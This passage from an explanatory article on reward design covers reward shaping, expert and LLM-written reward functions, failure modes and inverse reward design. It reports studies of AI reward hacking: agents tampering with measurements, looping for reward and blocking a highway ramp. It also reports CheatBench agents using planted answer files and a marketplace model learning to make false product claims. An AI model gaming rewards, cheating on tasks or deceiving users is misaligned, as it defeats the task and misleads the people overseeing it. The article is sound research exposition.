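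Engineers seldom use potential-based shaping in practice. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most of the successful work in robotics has relied on plain bonuses, which lack its guarantee that the optimal behaviour stays the same. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. None of the eight they studied in detail separated these from the true reward. A heavy crash penalty may teach a system that still drives badly never to move, so a temporary distortion can be justified. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But if shaping rewards stay mixed in, anyone who later reads the function as a description of what the engineer wanted will conclude that the engineer valued staying near the lane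 centre for its own sake.

### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, write reward functions. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and is hungry after any step on which it didn't eat. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

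A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct from the start, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate. Their rewards led to the right behaviour for 25 of the 30 participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 wrote reward functions that failed to define the task, even though it was a toy task and they already knew its scoring rule.

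The usual cause was grading each condition by how good it seemed, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. Because rewards add up, the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though the ranking looks reasonable. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation.

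Booth and colleagues also report overfitting, meaning that a reward function works well with one algorithm or setting and badly with others. Among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected function scored about 138,000 over training, while the submitted one scored about 1,000. This is a strict test, since participants were asked to submit one good combination, not a reward function that worked everywhere.

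The computer experiments are harder to dismiss. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different discount factors and compared how the functions ranked. The rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The scores covered all of training, so they reflect both how well a function defines the task and how quickly an agent learns from it. Booth and colleagues recommend separating the two by defining one reward for the task and another as a setting of the learning algorithm.

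In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that non-experts specified reward functions about as accurately as goals, though they strongly preferred specifying goals. The tasks were simple and deterministic, and participants were told what behaviour to aim for. The study also required only that the intended behaviour be among the best under a specification for it to count as correct. A reward of zero everywhere would pass, since it makes all behaviour equally good, although the study counts such underspecification separately.

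### Reward code from a description in words

A language model can write the reward function. Text2Reward, an early system, turned a goal in ordinary language into a Python reward function, with a person in the loop. Eureka automated the revisions. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its model writes reward code, receives a summary of how training went, and improves the code.

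Later systems mostly refine this loop. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), one model identifies what each number in the system's state represents, another writes several candidate functions, and unit tests check that the code runs. *PROF* (2025) ranks candidate functions before refining the best. *RF-Agent* (2026) tracks each component of the reward during training to help the model choose which ones to reweight or replace. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single function for a long task becomes too complex, and divides the task into short stages.

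A person's remarks can prompt the same kind of revision. *MLREF* (2026) splits the reward code into modules and lets the model add a module, modify a module's code, or rewrite a module along with its specification, giving a reason each time. The method takes no remarks from people after the initial description, but these operations would suit them well. If the flight buyer complains about a red-eye, the model can add a penalty for overnight flights, and if she complains about too many stops, it can increase the existing penalty for stops. The model has to infer which feature she meant and how much it matters to her. Somebody can check the resulting line of code, which they couldn't do with a neural network's weights.

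Even with these refinements, automatic revision requires an existing way to score the task, because *RF-Agent* prompts the model for a function with a higher task score. That works for tuning a shaping reward, but when nobody has written down what a person wants, automatic revision is just a faster form of trial and error.

Results with current models are mixed. *Residual Reward Models* had GPT-5 write five candidates per task, kept the one that ran best, and corrected it with preferences. On simulated manipulation tasks, this did better than starting from a simple hand-written reward, but on locomotion it learned more slowly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested Gemini 3 on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. When asked directly for a reward function, Gemini 3 often did no better with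 an extremely detailed description of the true reward than with no description.

Their alternative divides the work much as Shi and Knox do. Two copies of the model, one playing the stakeholder and one a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as a long, strict lockdown with fewer critical cases and lighter rules with more. Choices between these outcomes determine the weights, and no agent has to act in the environment first. This gave rewards closer to the true one than prompting the model to write the whole function at once, both when simulated answers came from the true reward and when the model answered using the same written statement of objectives that the direct prompt contained.

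## How partial reward functions fail and how to detect it

A partial reward function can fail in at least five ways, each with its own warning sign. One is leaving something out, as when the flight program bought a red-eye because the buyer never mentioned red-eyes. Most of the systematic evidence comes from simulations in which researchers know the true reward but train the agent on a faulty one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty reward functions in four simulations: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. With five of the nine, the true reward fell as agents got better at earning the faulty one.

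### Leaving something out

In the pandemic simulation, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep the social distancing rules. The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost, but the written reward omits political cost. Larger agents learned to impose restrictions early, which kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But residents would have lived under strict rules while seeing few infections, which Pan and colleagues expect could cause unrest. An omission shows up as behaviour that is extreme in some respect the reward function doesn't cover.

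Some omissions are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, a set of rooms that scores higher on the written reward is never worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much. In this example, an omission is safe if the unrewarded rooms are together worth no more than any single rewarded room.

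Omissions do the most harm when a system optimises strongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0.

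| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, revenue and engagement rise a lot while diversity and well-being fall only a little, so both rewards rise. After the halfway point, each further gain is smaller than the loss of diversity and well-being that comes with it. The last step adds only 0.14 to the written reward and removes all the remaining diversity and well-being, worth 2. A weak optimiser might never get that far, but a strong one will, because the written reward doesn't include the loss.

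Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimising a partial reward function converges, every attribute the function leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If that value is low enough, the person ends up worse off than at the start. The proof assumes that all the attributes compete for limited resources, which isn't always true. For example, in one Riverraid test, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and ignored the game's score. More capable agents still scored better, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints.

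### Small rewards and stand-in features

Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward while doing badly by the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* attributes many cases to people misjudging how small rewards add up. A racing agent may circle through the same checkpoints forever because the points eventually exceed the reward for finishing. In Booth and colleagues' study, the participant whose reward function favoured drinking forever made the same mistake. The sign of this mistake is a return that keeps growing with episode length while the task remains unfinished. Doubling the time limit roughly doubles the return of an agent that loops, but barely changes the return of one that finishes.

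Language models can fall into such loops too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested them on text versions of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of toy environments. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a tile that gave a reward and then stepped back, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and also earned more of the visible reward (24.1 against 9.4), so GPT-5-mini's loop was poor play by both measures and not a clean example of reward hacking.

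A different problem arises when a feature stands in for something that is harder to measure. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars among many simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, but one written reward uses average speed. Smaller models merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the on-ramp and never merged. The average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The sign of this problem is that the feature improves while the thing it stands for gets worse, so somebody has to measure that thing at least occasionally.

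The true reward in the glucose simulation depends on whose wishes count. In Pan and colleagues' version, the written reward is the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, even after counting savings on emergency visits at $1,350 each. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses the roles. Its written reward puts cost before health, and the agent lets the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range to save money on insulin.

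In Pan and colleagues' tests, wrong weights made the true reward fall less often than wrong or missing features did. It fell with one of the four reward functions that had the right features but wrong weights, and with three of the four that had a wrong or missing feature. This is only weak evidence, because there were few cases and the researchers chose them by hand.

### Faulty measurements and unfamiliar situations

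Sometimes the agent can interfere with the measurement. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment, which Laidlaw and colleagues added to Pan and colleagues' simulations, where a robot has to keep tomatoes watered. The written reward counts the tomatoes that appear watered, and all of them do when the robot stands in the sprinkler. This failure produces a sudden rise in reward with no matching change in the world, so detecting it requires a second measurement that the agent can't affect.

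In Çağatan and Zhao's version, GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 in visible reward but only 3.4 in true reward, so about three quarters of its visible reward came from tomatoes that only looked watered. The prompts didn't explain the aim or the rewards, so some of this may have been accidental. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded it.

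People also apply reward functions in situations that the designer never considered. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design*, for instance, meets lava, which its designer hadn't thought of when setting weights for grass and dirt. Software bugs can also create unexpected situations. Some of the Riverraid agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they survived without shooting and earned a high reward. Another of Pan and colleagues' traffic rewards measured speed only near the merge, which also lowered the true reward. A city that measures speed only on highways may likewise push congestion onto local streets.

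This kind of failure shows up as behaviour unlike anything the reward function's writer looked at. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such failures automatically by comparing a new agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They measured how often a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors they reported fell below 60% on at least one task.

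Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose experiment suggests a reason. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes almost the same actions as the trusted agent, but its patient ends up in a very different condition. Training an agent with a penalty for taking different actions from the trusted agent gave a true reward of about −73,400, slightly worse than the trusted agent's −72,600. Penalising differences in both states and actions raised it to −47,600. Detectors would probably also do better if they compared the states that agents reach.

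### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues made their agents more capable by enlarging the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, training them for longer, and giving them more precise actions and better observations. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. With four of the nine reward functions, the true reward fell abruptly once the network reached a certain size. They call this a phase transition, because the agent switches to a different strategy, such as blocking the ramp instead of merging. Tests on a smaller agent would have given little warning of the drop.

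The correlation between the two rewards gave little warning of reward hacking either. In most cases it was clearly positive early in training and stayed positive, though weaker, in agents that were already reward hacking.

Çağatan and Zhao recently found partly similar results for language models. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible reward. This raised the visible reward but didn't improve the true reward, and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

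*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on difficult tasks with a planted shortcut, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer shortcuts than three newer models from the same companies, and used a smaller share of those they found. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next action. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

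These rates do not show that larger models generally cheat more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against that inference because models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. The software a model runs in can also affect how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose agent program instead of Meta's own, the model's average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%.

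*EvalSafetyGap* reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of any model, while Claude Opus 4.5, which was more successful, had a rate of 0%. How a model is trained therefore seems to affect its exploit rate at least as much as its general ability does.

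### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers define reward hacking in different ways. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues instead define a relation between two reward functions. The functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

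J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. In other words, the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. It doesn't matter whether training would ever produce either policy.

This standard is so strict that nearly every partial reward function fails it if policies may act at random. Two reward functions are then hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. Rewarding the cleaning robot for just the attic and the bedroom was safe when the robot had to choose a fixed set of rooms. But suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy gets a higher written reward than the second, 0.5 against 0, but a lower true reward, 0.5 against 1.

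Laidlaw and colleagues compare the agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Their definition has two conditions:

- The written reward has a positive correlation with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces.
- A policy optimised for the written reward earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first condition excludes reward functions that were never reasonable, and the second excludes results that are merely mediocre.

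Suppose that the buyer's four flights from earlier are all on sale on the same day. The program buys the $6 red-eye, with a true reward of −9. The written reward ranks this flight above the $8 daytime flight and the true reward ranks it below, so the two functions are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. For Laidlaw and colleagues, it depends on how the buyer used to choose:

- If she picked one of the four at random, her average true reward was −8.75 and the correlation was 0.72. The red-eye is worse than her average, so this is reward hacking.
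- If she took the one-stop flight half the time and otherwise picked one of the other three at random, her average was −9.5. The red-eye is an improvement, so this isn't reward hacking.

Skalse and colleagues' definition is better for asking whether anything could go wrong, while Laidlaw and colleagues' is better for deciding whether training did more harm than good. The second is more useful in practice, although the answer depends on the choice of base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found reward hacking in this sense in all the simulations they tried. These are the true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

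| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the written reward | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

### Checks before training

Some of these failures are detectable before training. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks in their study of driving rewards. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, while the other four, which include looking for missing or redundant features, only give warnings. Three of the checks need little more than arithmetic.

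The writer of a reward function can test it by ranking a few trajectories in order of preference, calculating their returns, and checking whether the two orders match. The trajectories should include a success, a failure and doing nothing. The seven driving rewards that favoured a crash over staying parked failed this check. Optimisation tends to push omitted features to their worst values, so the list should also include trajectories that succeed but are terrible in some respect the function leaves out, such as a punctual drive with violent braking.

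One way to detect a faulty partial reward function is to look for loops that give positive reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each checkpoint and 20 for the delivery, with a limit of 200 steps. A direct route with five checkpoints earns 25. If the robot can pass the same checkpoint every four steps, circling until the limit earns 50, so never delivering earns more than delivering directly. Rewarding each checkpoint only once removes the incentive to circle.

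Knox and colleagues found no obvious loops in the driving rewards, probably because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight groups that described their design process had worked this way. To test a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with the bad behaviour, changing only that behaviour, and comparing the two returns.

**One check is to calculate the trade-offs that the weights imply.** If the crash penalty equals the reward for a completed trip, as in the earlier example, each completed trip offsets one crash. On a 10-kilometre route, with crashes halfway, that allows one crash every 15 kilometres. All nine driving rewards failed this check because they allowed far too many crashes.

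These checks find only the problems that somebody thinks to look for. Ranking trajectories would have revealed the flaw in the average-speed reward only if the list had included a car that never merges. The writer still needs to watch the trained agent, preferably in situations that weren't used to design the reward.

### How judgements of behaviour fail

One weakness of instance-level feedback is that each comparison yields at most one bit of information, so learning a reward may take many comparisons. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that choosing each pair based on earlier answers can greatly reduce that number, but this requires immediate and reliable answers.

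Careless answers contain much less information than careful ones. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the person's attention as the β in the Bradley–Terry model. For close comparisons, the information in an answer is proportional to β squared, so an answer given with half the attention contains about a quarter of the information. Answers given with no attention contain no information, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

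People may also judge behaviour before its consequences are clear. *RLHS* (2025) trained a language model to advise customers in a simulated marketplace. When feedback measured customers' immediate satisfaction, their ratings rose during training while the real value to them fell, eventually below zero. The model learned to make false claims, such as that a product had 8K resolution when it didn't. When feedback accounted for simulated later outcomes, the real value rose. A written penalty for false claims might also have helped, but only if someone had thought of it and the system could tell which claims were false.

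A reward model can also fit people's judgements for the wrong reasons, which researchers call causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks. The reward models predicted 93% to 98% of new preferences correctly, but the robots trained on them did badly:

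| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even past it. This resembles the problem with average speed, except that nobody chose the faulty feature and there was no line of code to inspect. A hand-written reward for closeness to the mouth would have avoided this mistake.

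The learned reward gave the bad feeding policy more than twice the score of the good one, so the score couldn't have revealed the problem. A person who saw the spoon behind somebody's head would reject the policy immediately. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied examples and asking for new preferences as training goes on.

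## Treating the written reward as evidence about the true one

The flight program bought a red-eye because it treated the buyer's two weights as a complete definition of what she wanted. But she wrote them while looking at two daytime flights, and many different true rewards could have led her to write the same weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a learning system should work out which true rewards these are and how likely each one is. They call this inverse reward design, because the system reasons backwards from a reward function to what its designer wanted.

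### From the designer's wishes to the written reward and back

The method starts with a model of how people design rewards. The designer has a training environment in mind, a set of proxy rewards she could write, and some idea of how the agent would behave under each. She tries to pick a proxy that makes the agent behave well in that environment, as judged by her true reward. The learning system has all of this information except the true reward, and it also has the proxy she picked.

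The assumption connecting the proxy to the true reward is that the designer is more likely to write a proxy whose behaviour earns more true reward in the training environment. This is a fair description of trial-and-error design. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that builds a warehouse full of mock homes and hires roboticists to adjust the reward until the robot behaves well there. The resulting reward contains good information about homes like those in the warehouse, but very little about anything else.

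As a formula, the assumption is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w for a candidate set of true weights. φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the agent follows w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is the true return of that behaviour if w is correct. The rationality parameter β in this case expresses how good she is at designing rewards. The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to 1.

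Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before seeing the proxy. The left side is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference with how people understand language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The system likewise interprets a reward function in light of the others the designer could have written.

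### The flight buyer's posterior

Suppose β is 1, and the program starts with a fixed value of −1 for each dollar and two equally likely values for a stop, −5 and −0.5. The buyer could have written a function that picks the $7 nonstop flight or one that picks the $6 flight with a stop, and she wrote the first.

| True weight of a stop | True reward, nonstop | True reward, one stop | Likelihood of what she wrote | Posterior |
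|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −7 | −11 | 0.98 | 72% |
| −0.5 | −7 | −6.5 | 0.38 | 28% |

The nonstop flight has a true reward of −7 in both rows, so exp(w·φ̃) is the same for both candidates. All the evidence comes from Z(w), which depends on how good the one-stop flight was. If a stop really counted −0.5, the one-stop flight would have been slightly better, and she would probably have written a function that picked it.

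With two flights and β at 1, these likelihoods are exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities of preferring the nonstop flight, so her written function provides as much evidence as one comparison between the two flights. The −5 she wrote affects the posterior only by making the nonstop flight score higher, and −2 would have given the same posterior. If the two candidates for the true weight were −5 and −2, the posterior probability of −5 would be only 57%.

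This loses information when the writer knows her weights well, because it reduces a description of the whole task to a statement about behaviour in one environment. It is useful when she doesn't, as with many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study. Ignoring the exact numbers also deals with shaping rewards, because a bonus that speeds up learning without changing the final behaviour leaves φ̃ and the posterior unchanged.

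The result depends on which reward functions the program treats as available to her. If nine of the ten functions she could have written pick the nonstop, her choice is weak evidence, and the posterior probability of −5 falls from 72% to 54%.

Neither training flight was a red-eye, so every possible red-eye weight gives her written function the same likelihood. If the program started with 50% on a weight of 0 and 50% on −3, it still has 50% on each. If a $6 nonstop red-eye had also been on the training list and her function had picked it, the probability that she doesn't mind red-eyes would have risen to 86%, assuming that a stop is known to count −5 and that there is one possible written function for each of the three flights.

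### Approximating the normalising constant

Z(w) has only two terms in the flight example, but in general it has one for every proxy the designer might have written. Calculating each term requires solving a planning problem to find how an agent would behave under that proxy. Six features with five possible values per weight give 15,625 planning problems to solve, and 15,625 terms to add up for every candidate. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral that no program can calculate exactly.

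Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and adds up the terms for those:

Z(w) ≈ Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the behaviour that the i-th sampled proxy produces. They found that it helped to include the candidate w in the sample. This makes sense, because a small random sample may contain only proxies that are terrible by w's standards, and almost anything the designer wrote would then look like a good choice.

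The other approximation adds up trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

where ξ runs over all the trajectories in the training environment. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the written reward. It then pretends that a person demonstrated this behaviour β times and infers a reward from the demonstrations. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have received.

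In the flight example, the two formulas agree when β is 1. When β is 2, the original formula gives a 79% posterior for −5. The approximation pretends there were two demonstrations, so it squares the likelihoods of 0.98 and 0.38 and gives 87%. When β is 5, the original gives 93% and the approximation gives 99%. The approximation is more confident because it treats one act of writing as several independent demonstrations. It doesn't make the program any more confident about red-eyes, because repeating the purchase of a daytime flight adds no evidence about them.

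### Planning with an uncertain reward

The posterior doesn't determine what the program should do. In the later choice between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop, the possible true rewards are:

| Flight | If a red-eye counts 0 | If a red-eye counts −3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 red-eye | −6 | −9 | −7.5 | −9 |
| $8 daytime | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A planner that maximises the average reward buys the red-eye, as the literal program did, and would switch to the daytime flight only if the probability of −3 were above two thirds. A planner that maximises the worst-case reward buys the daytime flight, which is what the buyer wants. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that maximising the average "isn't going to do much different" from following the written reward literally. This is why the researchers combine their inference with risk-averse planning, which avoids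 options whose reward is uncertain.

Caution is the worse policy, however, going by the posterior alone. The averaging planner loses the buyer 1 if she minds red-eyes, and the cautious planner loses her 2 if she doesn't. With even odds, the expected regret is 0.5 for averaging and 1 for caution. Caution therefore needs another justification. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell argued that unforeseen situations can be catastrophic in ways the prior doesn't represent. Unfamiliar ground might be lava or a magic carpet that carries the robot to its goal, and the two are equally plausible under a symmetrical prior. Risk aversion is a rough substitute for a prior that puts more weight on disasters.

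Hadfield-Menell's first risk-averse planner failed completely, and the cause took a long time to find. Adding a constant to every reward in a candidate function changes neither behaviour nor the posterior, so the inference leaves these constants arbitrary. But they can determine which candidate is the worst case. Suppose the candidate in which red-eyes count 0 has 4 subtracted from every flight. The red-eye's possible rewards are then −10 and −9, and the daytime flight's are −12 and −8. The planner now buys the red-eye because the arbitrary constant has made the daytime flight's worst case lower than the red-eye's.

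The solution is to choose a reference point that has the same reward under every candidate. The table above implicitly uses buying nothing, with a reward of 0. The planner also buys the daytime flight if the reference point is the $7 daytime flight from the training set. If the reference point is the red-eye, its reward is 0 under both candidates while the daytime flight's worst case is −2, so the planner buys the red-eye. The reference point therefore determines what the system falls back on when it is uncertain, and somebody has to choose it for the system.

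In a preliminary test on a simulated robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points: the starting position, the average features of behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. The training average worked best. They suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like those from training.

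They also compared taking the worst case over a whole trajectory with taking it separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, since a different candidate can be the worst at every step, but it was much more reliable when the planner had only a sample of candidates. Suppose the planner has three candidates, and each of two unfamiliar terrains has a 50% chance of being bad in any one of them. The step-by-step version treats both terrains as bad if each is bad in at least one candidate, which has a 77% chance of happening. The whole-trajectory version needs a single candidate that penalises both, and the chance of that is only 58%.

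Planning against many candidate reward functions is also slow. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) infers a posterior from demonstrations instead of a written reward, then condenses the posterior into a single cautious set of weights at the end of training. The robot can then plan with one reward function as it drives.

### The Lavaland experiments

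Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The designer forgets about lava. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation to infer a posterior over the true reward and planned for the worst case at each step. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

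In the side-effects condition, the robot can recognise all four kinds of ground, but nobody has thought about the weight for lava, so the literal robot may drive straight through it. The inferring robot has learned nothing about lava's weight, because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. Its candidates therefore include some with a heavy penalty for lava, and it goes around.

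In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors whose readings always agree during training. On the test maps, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. A literal robot may head for the lava if its reward relies on the second sensor. The inferring robot takes into account that a reward based on the first sensor would have worked just as well in training, so it favours a target that both sensors detect.

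In the hardest conditions, the robot gets no terrain labels. It observes 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depend on the terrain, and none of them specifically indicates lava. The designer wants a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the proxy is a weighted sum of the raw numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, a classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the weights apply to its labels.

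Inference reduced contact with lava in the side-effects and hacking conditions. It worked about as well with raw numbers. All the robots did worse with the classifier. It labels each square separately, so on a map with several squares of lava there is a fair chance that one of them looks like a target. The classifier's labels also discard much of the information the robot needs to notice that a square is unusual.

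These results show that the same inference can help with two different faults in a reward function, without anyone telling the robot which to expect. They are weaker evidence that the inference makes a robot more useful, because the researchers counted only contact with lava, and a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. The researchers also chose the planner in preliminary tests on the side-effects and hacking conditions. The main experiment includes neither a robot that averages over the posterior nor one that just avoids unfamiliar ground, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the inference from the benefit of caution.

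The researchers did not ask anyone else to write a reward for these experiments. They picked the proxies at random in the conditions with terrain labels and set the values themselves in the others. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for a realistic task with a reward obtained from a human. Another complained that the paper hardly discussed the prior, which is all the system has to go on for red-eyes and lava.

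### Limits of the method

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would go around an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. They suggest asking the designer about uncertain cases. They also note that planning inside the inference is a bottleneck in complex environments.

The method can find the true reward only if something close to it is among the candidates, which are all weighted sums of features. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell described related simulations to AXRP, in which a robot inferred a person's wishes from their orders. Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out, but missing features could make it confidently wrong. Mindermann and colleagues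 still require the written reward to be a weighted sum, but they allow the true reward to take any form for which a program can approximate a posterior.

Inverse reward design also uses a simple model of the designer's mistakes. It treats them as random, and as less likely the more true reward they lose. But designers also make systematic mistakes, as Booth and colleagues' experts did. If a designer never notices the bad behaviour that results, inverse reward design treats that behaviour as evidence of what she wants. Writing rewards for several environments helps only partly. Ratner and colleagues apply the same likelihood to each reward and combine the results, assuming that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. That assumption fails when a designer repeats a mistake, and one who forgets red-eyes in one environment may well forget them in the others.

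Hadfield-Menell pointed out in the interview that designers also choose their training environments for a reason. Someone who puts a fragile vase in the middle of a test course is communicating that vases matter. The model does not include this information because it takes the environment as given.

### Later approaches to caution

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) measures how much true reward a robot loses by being cautious. The robot moved around a 12-by-12 grid and updated its posterior as simulated designers answered more questions. The paper compares two forms of caution: planning for the worst case, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance of reward and certainty. But while the posterior was still broad, the cautious robot took very safe routes and earned much less than a robot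 that used averages. This loss shrank abruptly at about the point where the averaging robot's behaviour also became optimal. Caution did make the outcome more certain, and it nearly halved the variance when new features appeared and the robot was very unsure of their weights.

Liampas uses the term "blindness to success" for the tendency to avoid uncertainty at the expense of the goal. In the flight example, the red-eye's possible rewards of −6 and −9 have a variance of 2.25. If the planner subtracts 100 times the variance, one of the settings Liampas tried, the red-eye scores −232.5. The planner would then pay $232 for a daytime flight to avoid an inconvenience worth at most $3, whereas a worst-case planner would pay no more than $9.

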